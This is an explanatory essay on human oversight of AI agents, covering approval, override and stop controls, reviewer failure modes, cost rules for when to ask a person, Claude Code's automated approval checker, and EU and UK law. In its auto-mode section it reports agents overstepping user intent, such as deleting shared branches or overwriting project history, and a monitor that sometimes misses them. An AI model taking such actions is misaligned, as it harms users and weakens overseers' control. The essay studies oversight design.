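# Human approval, override and redirection in AI workflows, and how to test them against absent or mistaken operators

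## What can a person do inside an AI workflow?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to keep an automated system from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on monitoring what the system does and intervening when something has to change. For decades, the people doing this work were mostly in control rooms and cockpits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that much of it now falls to ordinary users, because AI products rely on their users to check answers and permit actions.

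A workflow is a chain of steps that leads from a request to a result. In an AI workflow, an AI system, often an agent, carries out some or all of the steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call.

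A touchpoint is a place in a workflow where a person can see, decide or intervene. The person responsible for it is the operator, and an operator who has to judge a particular proposal or output is a reviewer. People often call any such arrangement "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven, including setting the goal, approving a plan, inspecting the finished work and investigating an incident. Each job comes with different information, delay and workload.

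In this example, which uses invented figures, a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, drafts a payment, sends it and notifies the supplier. It handles 500 payments a day, and 1% of them have an error, such as the wrong amount or the wrong bank account. A wrong payment costs the company $4,000 on average. Reviewing a payment takes a person 3 minutes and costs $3. If nobody catches the errors, the company loses $20,000 a day on five wrong payments. Reviewing all 500 would take 25 hours of staff time and cost $1,500, much less than the loss, but reviewers would still have to spot the wrong payments while seeing 99 correct ones for each.

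### Before, during and after an action

Approval is permission a person gives before the system carries out a proposed action. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes one form of it in its product documentation. The agent pauses before calling a particular function, the application shows the user the function's name and the values the agent would use, and the user approves or rejects the call. For the invoice agent, the user would see "send payment" with an amount and an account number.

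Approval can prevent a wrong payment if the reviewer can recognise it as wrong from what is on the screen. But it causes delay, and people can approve only so many actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. The document recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is, along with monitoring and batch review.

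A person can do some of the most useful work before an agent starts a task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers prepared by writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, working out a plan with it and cutting large jobs into small ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for such limits on theoretical grounds. Constant intervention in single actions removes the autonomy that makes an agent useful, while intervention based on overall patterns can come too late, since some patterns become visible only after the harm. A $10,000 cap on payments works even when no one is watching, but it doesn't stop a wrong payment of $4,000.

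Monitoring a system while it runs cannot reliably prevent the first error, but it can limit how many follow. If the invoice agent's payments are spread over an eight-hour day, about one goes out each minute, so an operator who takes ten minutes to notice a fault lets roughly ten more through. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for agents whose actions are irreversible, and that agents operating at superhuman speed are hard to oversee at all. Monitoring also depends on someone watching, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents live. Those who did mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, so habits elsewhere may differ.

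An audit looks at finished work, so it can find an error, start the recovery of lost money and lead to a change that prevents the next error, but it can't prevent the one it finds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent asks a person only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control". For agents that can take irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions and a way to undo them where technically feasible.

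Audits have one advantage over approval in that they cover many cases at once. Gaube and colleagues give a medical example in which a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, while a system designer looking across many cases can see that the model's performance is drifting and retrain it. Similarly, a monthly audit might show that most of the wrong payments came from one supplier's odd invoice layout, a pattern that a reviewer looking at a single invoice could not see.

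### Seven ways to act

What an operator can do at a touchpoint comes down to a handful of actions.

| Action | What the operator does | Instance in the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Permits a proposed action as it stands | Releases a $2,300 payment that matches its order |
| Reject | Refuses a proposed action, so that it does not happen | Refuses to pay for goods that never arrived |
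| Edit | Corrects a detail of a proposal and lets it go ahead | Changes $8,400 to $4,800, the sum on the invoice |
| Override | Replaces the system's decision or output with their own | Pays an invoice that the agent had marked as a duplicate |
| Redirect | Changes the goal, limits or method of a running system and lets it continue | Tells the agent to hold payments to suppliers with new bank details and carry on with the rest |
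| Stop | Halts the system | Halts the run after one supplier receives three payments for the same invoice |
| Undo | Reverses the effects of an action already taken | Cancels a transfer that the bank has not yet settled |

Software that offers one of these actions may not offer the others. A yes-or-no prompt lets the operator only approve or reject. AWS also documents a pattern in which the agent returns the proposed call to the surrounding application, where someone can change the values before the call runs.

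Stopping an agent is easy to confuse with undoing what it has already done. If an operator stops the agent after payment 300, the first 300 payments have still gone out. To reverse them, the company needs the cooperation of a bank, or of a supplier who already has the money. The company can send a correction to the notice the supplier received, but the supplier has already read the original.

### How the human part can fail

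Every one of these actions depends on a person, and the person can fail in at least six ways.

A request for approval may go unanswered because nobody is on duty, or because two people are and each assumes that the other is looking. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, where neither might take responsibility. An operator may also answer too late, after the bank has settled the transfer, or answer on time but click "approve" without reading the request. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this inattention develops through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated approval requests.

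A careful reviewer can still approve something wrong, such as a forged invoice. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer can also make a false rejection, which means stopping or changing an action that was right. The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and measured rates are often disappointing.

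An uninformed operator can miss a problem despite being diligent. For example, a careful reviewer will let a payment through if the screen shows the amount and the supplier's name but not that the supplier's bank details changed the day before. Other operators see the problem but lack the authority or the means to halt the run.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A person who can only observe fails the first condition, and so does a person with a stop button that doesn't work. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, but if supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the paper blames the job rather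 than the operator. The fourth condition also exposes a gap in the list of six, which assumes good will and so misses a clerk who is present, punctual, attentive and well informed but colludes with a fraudulent supplier.

These failures are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A reviewer whose screen leaves out the bank details needs a better screen rather than training, but even a better screen will not help if nobody is looking at it.

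### Levels and ironies of automation

Engineers worked on these problems long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine doing the entire task alone. The middle levels resemble today's AI workflows: at level five the computer acts if the person approves, at level six it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it, and at level seven it acts and then reports what it did. An experimental manipulator arm at MIT from the same period already allowed two of the actions in the table. While the arm was running a stored program, such as one for taking a nut off a bolt, the operator could press a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

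Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels of automation were a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the original report was never meant to provide any. Newer scales focus more on the person. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, and treats autonomy as something developers choose, regardless of what the agent can do.

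*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published five years after the scale, is the classic account of what goes wrong. It discusses process plants and flight decks, and starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

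Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. An operator called in suddenly lacks both the skill and the feel, and the call tends to come when something unusual is happening and the job needs more skill than normal.

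Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, but then expects the operator to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

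Bainbridge's bleakest conclusion applies less well to paying invoices, since a reviewer with the invoice and the order at hand can check the agent's work against independent evidence, and the delay isn't dangerous. Her point about attention does apply, because a reviewer who spends three minutes on each payment would meet a wrong one only about every five hours. Mitchell and colleagues believe that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents and that long use of them wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

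### How common human involvement is

In February 2026, Anthropic published the best available count, an analysis of 998,481 tool calls randomly sampled from its public API, which other firms' software uses to access Claude. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these classifications by reading each tool call in context and judging whether a person was involved. When Anthropic's researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported one who wasn't there. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, though the data could also miss a review that took place later in a customer's own systems. The sample counts tool calls rather than deployments, so a coding agent that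 edits files all day counts for far more than an agent that sends a single payment. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks, at 67% of calls on highly complex ones compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic's researchers offer two explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.

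Even 0.8% of a sample this size is about 8,000 actions, some of them probably simulated. That figure is also an average over mostly software work, so it isn't much use for judging a particular workflow. The first three of the invoice agent's five steps produce only records and drafts that the company can correct. The last two, sending the money and telling the supplier, reach people outside the company.

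## Where should a person be asked to decide?

A request for approval is worth making if, on average, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Six numbers are enough to work this out for a single action.

### The rule for one action

Suppose first that the agent acts alone. The expected loss from an action is p · L, where p is the chance that the action is wrong and L is the loss if it is. For an average payment in the invoice example, this is 1% of $4,000, or $40.

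Now put a reviewer in front of the action. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong actions, the detection rate, which cuts the expected loss to p · (1 − d) · L. In return the company pays c for the review, including anything the delay costs. It also pays for false rejections. If the reviewer stops a share f of the right actions, and each of those mistakes costs R, that adds (1 − p) · f · R. Comparing the two totals gives the rule. Ask a person if

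p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · R

Suppose the company's reviewers catch half of the wrong payments and wrongly hold 2% of the correct ones, and each correct payment they hold costs $20 in phone calls and apologies. The left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × $4,000, or $20. The right side is $3 for the review plus 0.99 × 0.02 × $20 for wrongly held payments, which totals about $3.40. The company should ask a reviewer, and it gains about $16.60 per payment, or $8,300 a day, by doing so.

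If the average loss were $400 instead of $4,000, with the same error rate and equally good reviewers, the left side would fall to $2 and the company should not ask. If the loss stays at $4,000 but reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the left side is $4 and review is barely worth it. Detection rates can be nearly that low. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

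Delay can also make review a net loss. If suppliers give a discount for prompt payment and the approval queue makes the company miss it, c might rise by more than the $16.60 gained from review.

The rule's weakness is that it is applied to one action at a time and treats the detection rate, d, as fixed. In practice, d falls as requests multiply and approval fatigue sets in. In the payments example, review is no longer worthwhile once d drops below about 8.5%. A company that applies the rule separately to each of its 500 payments could ask for approval so often that none of the requests is worth making.

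This way of reasoning owes a lot to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated from a message's text how likely it was that the user wanted this. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, since the program could act or not and the user could want the help or not. With p now standing for the chance that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting is

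p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

and the formula for not acting has the same shape. Plotted against p, the two are straight lines that cross at a threshold, above which the program does better to act. LookOut also had a middle option. When it was fairly but not very confident, it asked.

*Ask* is the option that matters here, and whoever answers can be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out that possibility in its formula for the share of an agent's actions that should go unreviewed when errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread, the best share is (c − h) / (2βh), provided that h is below c and the result is no more than 1. In the worked example, h is a third of c and the best share is 0.78, so a person should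 review about a fifth of the actions. If h is above c, a person should review everything.

But the formula assumes that review catches every error. In the version of the payments example with $400 losses, an unreviewed payment carries an expected harm of $4 and a review costs $3, so under the formula the company should review every payment. If the reviewer misses half the errors, each review prevents only $2 of expected harm, and the company should review none.

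### Where to stop in a chain of steps

Most agents take many steps, and an early error can spoil every step after it. Checking every step is slow, but checking only at the end catches errors late. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how to space checks between these two extremes.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants handled errors in much the same way. They confirmed the result by comparing it with what they had expected. If something looked off, they diagnosed the problem, usually by reading the agent's record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards. Seven of the eight disliked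 checking only at the end, but checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant who imagined doing so said, "I'd rather do it myself."

The formula for spacing checks puts a time on each part of this pattern. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of activity takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

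T(i, j) = confirm + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ Q(i, m) · [(m − i) · diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) · redo + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, and Q(i, m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end if the remaining checks are in the best places, in other words the smallest T(j, k) for any later step k.

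Each confirmation takes the user time. If every step was correct, the task continues from step j. If step m was wrong, the user inspects m − i steps to find it and explains the correction, then the agent resumes from the last good step and repeats j − m + 1 steps. The user always checks after the final step, so a program can work backwards from there to find the best next check from every position. The full version lets times and success rates vary from step to step.

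It is best to space checks further apart when confirming takes longer, when it is quicker to find errors or redo the work, and when the agent is more reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and only a final check when it got 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

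Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% if the error came early and about 2% if it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% if the error came late. Their value therefore depends on when real agents go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared much later. That favours early checks, though an AI model did the tracing, and failed runs may give a misleading picture of errors that agents notice and repair.

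The 13.54% figure is subject to several conditions. The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that errors carry into later steps, that the user doesn't know the task well and has to go through the steps in order, and that if a step is correct, all the steps before it are too. It also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will recognise and locate the error, which participants in the first study failed to do in five of 40 trials.

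The simulated agent was also poor. It got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, which implies about one flawless run in three, and the researchers planted an error in six of every seven trials. With a better agent, there would be less time to save. The experiment compared the formula only with a single check at the end, so it can't show that the formula beats a simple rule such as stopping every four steps. In the researchers' simulations, randomly placed checks did almost as well when there were about the right number of them.

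Minimising time is the wrong goal for the invoice agent. The agent handles 99% of payments correctly, so a schedule built to save time would probably have one check, at the end, after the money had gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should account for more than time and require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The natural place to check this agent is between drafting the payment and sending it, when the reviewer can see all of its work and nothing has left the company.

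### Approving a plan or approving each action

Agent products mostly ask users to approve single actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogued what agent systems ask users to approve, and most of the 15 it counted asked about individual commands or calls. Manus, for instance, asked about every terminal command, and ChatGPT Actions asked about every call to an outside service.

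The alternative is for the agent to write a plan and ask for approval of the whole plan. Users seem to take these requests more seriously. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a particular command.

A higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people review them better, because it doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 1% of them, and a reviewer who rejects 3% may be too strict. Plans could be wrong more often than commands. They also leave more room for taste, so a developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong software library, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to add a requirement. Developers who ask for a plan may also be the ones who already intended to read it. A fair comparison would require planting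 known errors in both plans and commands and counting how many the reviewers caught.

One better argument for reviewing plans is that it costs less. Reviewing the invoice agent's plan for the day costs $10 if it takes ten minutes, compared with $1,500 for reviewing every payment. Suppose the plan has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that would spoil 20 payments, such as treating suppliers' quotes as invoices. A reviewer who catches half of such mistakes still saves an expected $400.

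The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied also offer some support. In 56 of the 95, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have led it to repeat the mistake. But agents revise their plans as they go, and not all of those faults would have been visible at the start. Another 34 faults arose while an agent was carrying out an action, too late for a review of the opening plan to catch them.

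A person approving a plan can't take into account what the agent has yet to find out. They might approve "Pay all invoices that match their orders" before the agent opens an invoice with new bank details. Plan approval and approval of individual actions therefore work best together, with the plan setting the general rules and the agent making a separate request for each action that falls outside them.

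### Sorting actions before asking

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which actions need a person's decision. The system checks each action against a list of things the agent may never do, then a list of things it may always do, and sends anything on neither list to a person. Designers draw up the lists by asking whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

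Scope, meaning how far an action's effects reach, is also a useful criterion. By that measure, the company needs to ask a person about only the invoice agent's last two steps, the payment and the notice to the supplier.

The expected-cost rule can then be used to choose which payments a person should review. If one in a hundred payments is wrong and a wrong payment loses its full amount, review is worthwhile above about $680. The threshold is much lower when there is reason for suspicion. For example, if one in ten payments to a changed bank account is wrong, it falls to about $67 for those payments.

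Governments have begun to write similar lists. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Singapore's framework for AI agents, which names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Its own principle on human oversight adds that these requirements can change over time. Developers can reduce approval requests for an agent that performs reliably, basing its autonomy on data instead of fixing it in advance.

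Those data should be interpreted carefully because they come from reviewers, who can miss errors. If reviewers catch half of the invoice agent's errors and the company counts only those, the measured error rate will be half the true rate.

Claude Code has gone furthest in using software to decide what a person sees. Since August 2026 its default on several paid plans has been "auto mode", in which an automated check takes over most approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

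| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | The action runs |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | The action runs, and the user can inspect the change later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project | A model checks the action before it runs |

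The check in the third tier has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. If it would block, it reviews the case again and reasons at length. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, since an attacker would hide instructions there.

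In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the full check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from its own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting shared branches of a project after a vague request to clean up. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of these but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so adding the second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more overeager actions through.

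With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model performing the automated check recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had permitted it. In one case, a user said to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the model took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval request carefully, and advises against substituting it for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

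Later tests on other material gave lower miss rates. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and improvements made during the exercise cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This last comparison is the weakest of these results, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. All of these results also come from the company that sells the product.

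When the check blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval. The person still makes decisions, but mainly in cases the software could not settle.

Suppose the invoice agent had an automated check with the March error rates. This is only an illustration, since those rates come from programming. Out of 500 payments, the check would block about six, four of which would contain errors. A reviewer who looked only at the blocked payments would find an error in two out of three, compared with one in a hundred across all payments.

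Reviewing the other 494 payments would be almost pointless. Only about 0.17% of them would be wrong, so a reviewer who caught half of the errors would save an average of $3.44 per payment at a cost of $3.40. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because errors the software misses may also be hard for people to see. Review would still be worthwhile for large payments, saving about $7.70 on a $9,000 payment that has passed the check.

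### How much review two similar agents need

A workflow can also use an agent's own confidence to decide which cases go to a person. How well this works varies between agents and can't be judged from their accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The test accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as sent to a human reviewer.

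If a share s of the answers stands without review, a share a of those is right, and reviewers get a share b of their cases right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

s · a + (1 − s) · b

The researchers used half the questions to choose the threshold that needed the least review, and the other half to test whether that threshold met the target.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. A company that chose GPT-5.4 for its extra 0.3 percentage points of accuracy would have to pay for about a third more review.

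The thresholds had to reach 81% on the first half of the questions, to leave a margin for bad luck on the second half. Choosing cases at random would have meant reviewing about 48% of them for either system, by the formula above. Confidence was therefore useful for choosing cases to review in both systems, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

The study used no human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, and the review percentages depend on that assumption. Because of it, none of the systems could reach a target above 90%, however many cases it sent to people. Reviewers who did worse than 90% would have to see more cases, and the cases they receive are the ones the AI found hard.

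### Where the law requires a person

The law requires human involvement in some decisions, regardless of the arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act does so for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them. Bengio and colleagues quote its requirements that a person be able to interrupt the system with a stop button and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

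For most high-risk systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The obligations for both makers and users now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The stand-alone group includes systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI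 has been published*). It probably doesn't include an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies, and it covers more than AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the first two, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

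Britain inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in effect since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the new articles apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without "meaningful human involvement".

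The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The accompanying draft impact assessment, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), mentions evidence that organisations are applying the idea of "meaningful" human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives employers a practical test. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A recruiter who clicks through an AI system's list of rejected candidates without the power to reinstate anyone would fail that test, as would a manager who audits the list a month later.

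## What must a reviewer be shown, and how long does review take?

What a review screen has to contain follows from the question the reviewer must answer, which is whether this particular action should happen.

The reviewer needs to see the exact action and its target. For a supplier payment, that means the amount and account number, not just "pay the supplier". They also need to know what would change, including side effects such as the notice to the supplier, and whether anyone could undo the action and until when, because that affects how careful they should be. They need the invoice, order and delivery note so they can check the proposal against documents the agent did not write.

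A reviewer also needs to see what the agent assumed, for example that a new account number on an invoice is genuine, and what it failed to find or never checked, such as a delivery note that isn't in the files. Designers can easily forget both, since nothing in the proposal points to them.

### Why the agent's summary is not enough

Agents usually summarise their own work, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to read only the summary. But if the agent has misread an invoice, its summary will probably contain the same mistake, so the reviewer will see no discrepancy between the summary and the proposal.

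In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant asked an agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The same weakness matters more in asylum cases. Since April 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used an AI tool to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the official who decides the claim reads the summary, and that the ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. A flawed summary doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, but an official who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice the flaw.

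A summary is more useful as a guide to the evidence, with each claim linked to the passage that supports it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant of this kind on people reviewing default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond. The assistant raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by over 25%. These reviewers had a set list of requirements to check, such as whether the debtor had agreed to the debt, but many tasks that people give to agents have no such list.

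### Two screens for one payment

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay $9,200 to Northfield Packaging. The amount matches the order, but the supplier's bank details changed yesterday and part of the delivery is unconfirmed.

| What the reviewer needs | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target | "Pay Northfield Packaging $9,200" | Send $9,200 to the account ending 4471, in the name of NP Trading |
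| What would change | Nothing | The money leaves today, the order closes and the supplier receives a notice |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Nothing | The company can cancel until 4 p.m.; after that it needs the receiving bank's help |
| Source evidence | "Invoice matches order" | The invoice, order and delivery note side by side, and the account used for the last six payments, ending 0926 |
| Assumptions | Nothing | The agent accepted the new bank details because they were on the invoice |
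| Not found or not checked | "All checks passed" | No delivery note for 8 of the 40 crates; nobody has phoned the supplier about the new account |

Everything on the poor screen is true. The amounts match, and the automated checks passed because they compared only amounts. A careful reviewer would have no reason to object. With the better screen, the same reviewer has two reasons to hold the payment and can see that the next step is to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

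The better screen also takes longer to read, and for 99 payments in 100 it would reveal no problem. It should therefore put any unusual detail, such as the new account for this payment, at the top.

### Does a better screen help people find errors?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on this question, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser for its user and logs its steps with screenshots.

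In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened six times. Only three participants noticed. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was using an unofficial website.

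The second study compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when a single step goes wrong.

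The gap between 39% and 65% is only six answers, and each format was used with different tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Tasks also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes each against six and a half for the other formats. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two formats gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any."

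For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full log, so that clicking a requirement or an assumption showed the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the standard display and four with the new one.

| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
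| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = correction × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives an effect size of -0.67, which is negative because the time fell. Multiplying by a correction factor slightly below 1, which stops small samples from exaggerating the effect, gives -0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, regardless of sign.

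The averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a detection rate of 54%. Accuracy rose only because false rejections fell from two to none. The new display made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

With so few people, these results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people moderately worse or much better. The interval for how much faster people found errors also includes zero. The interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday use.

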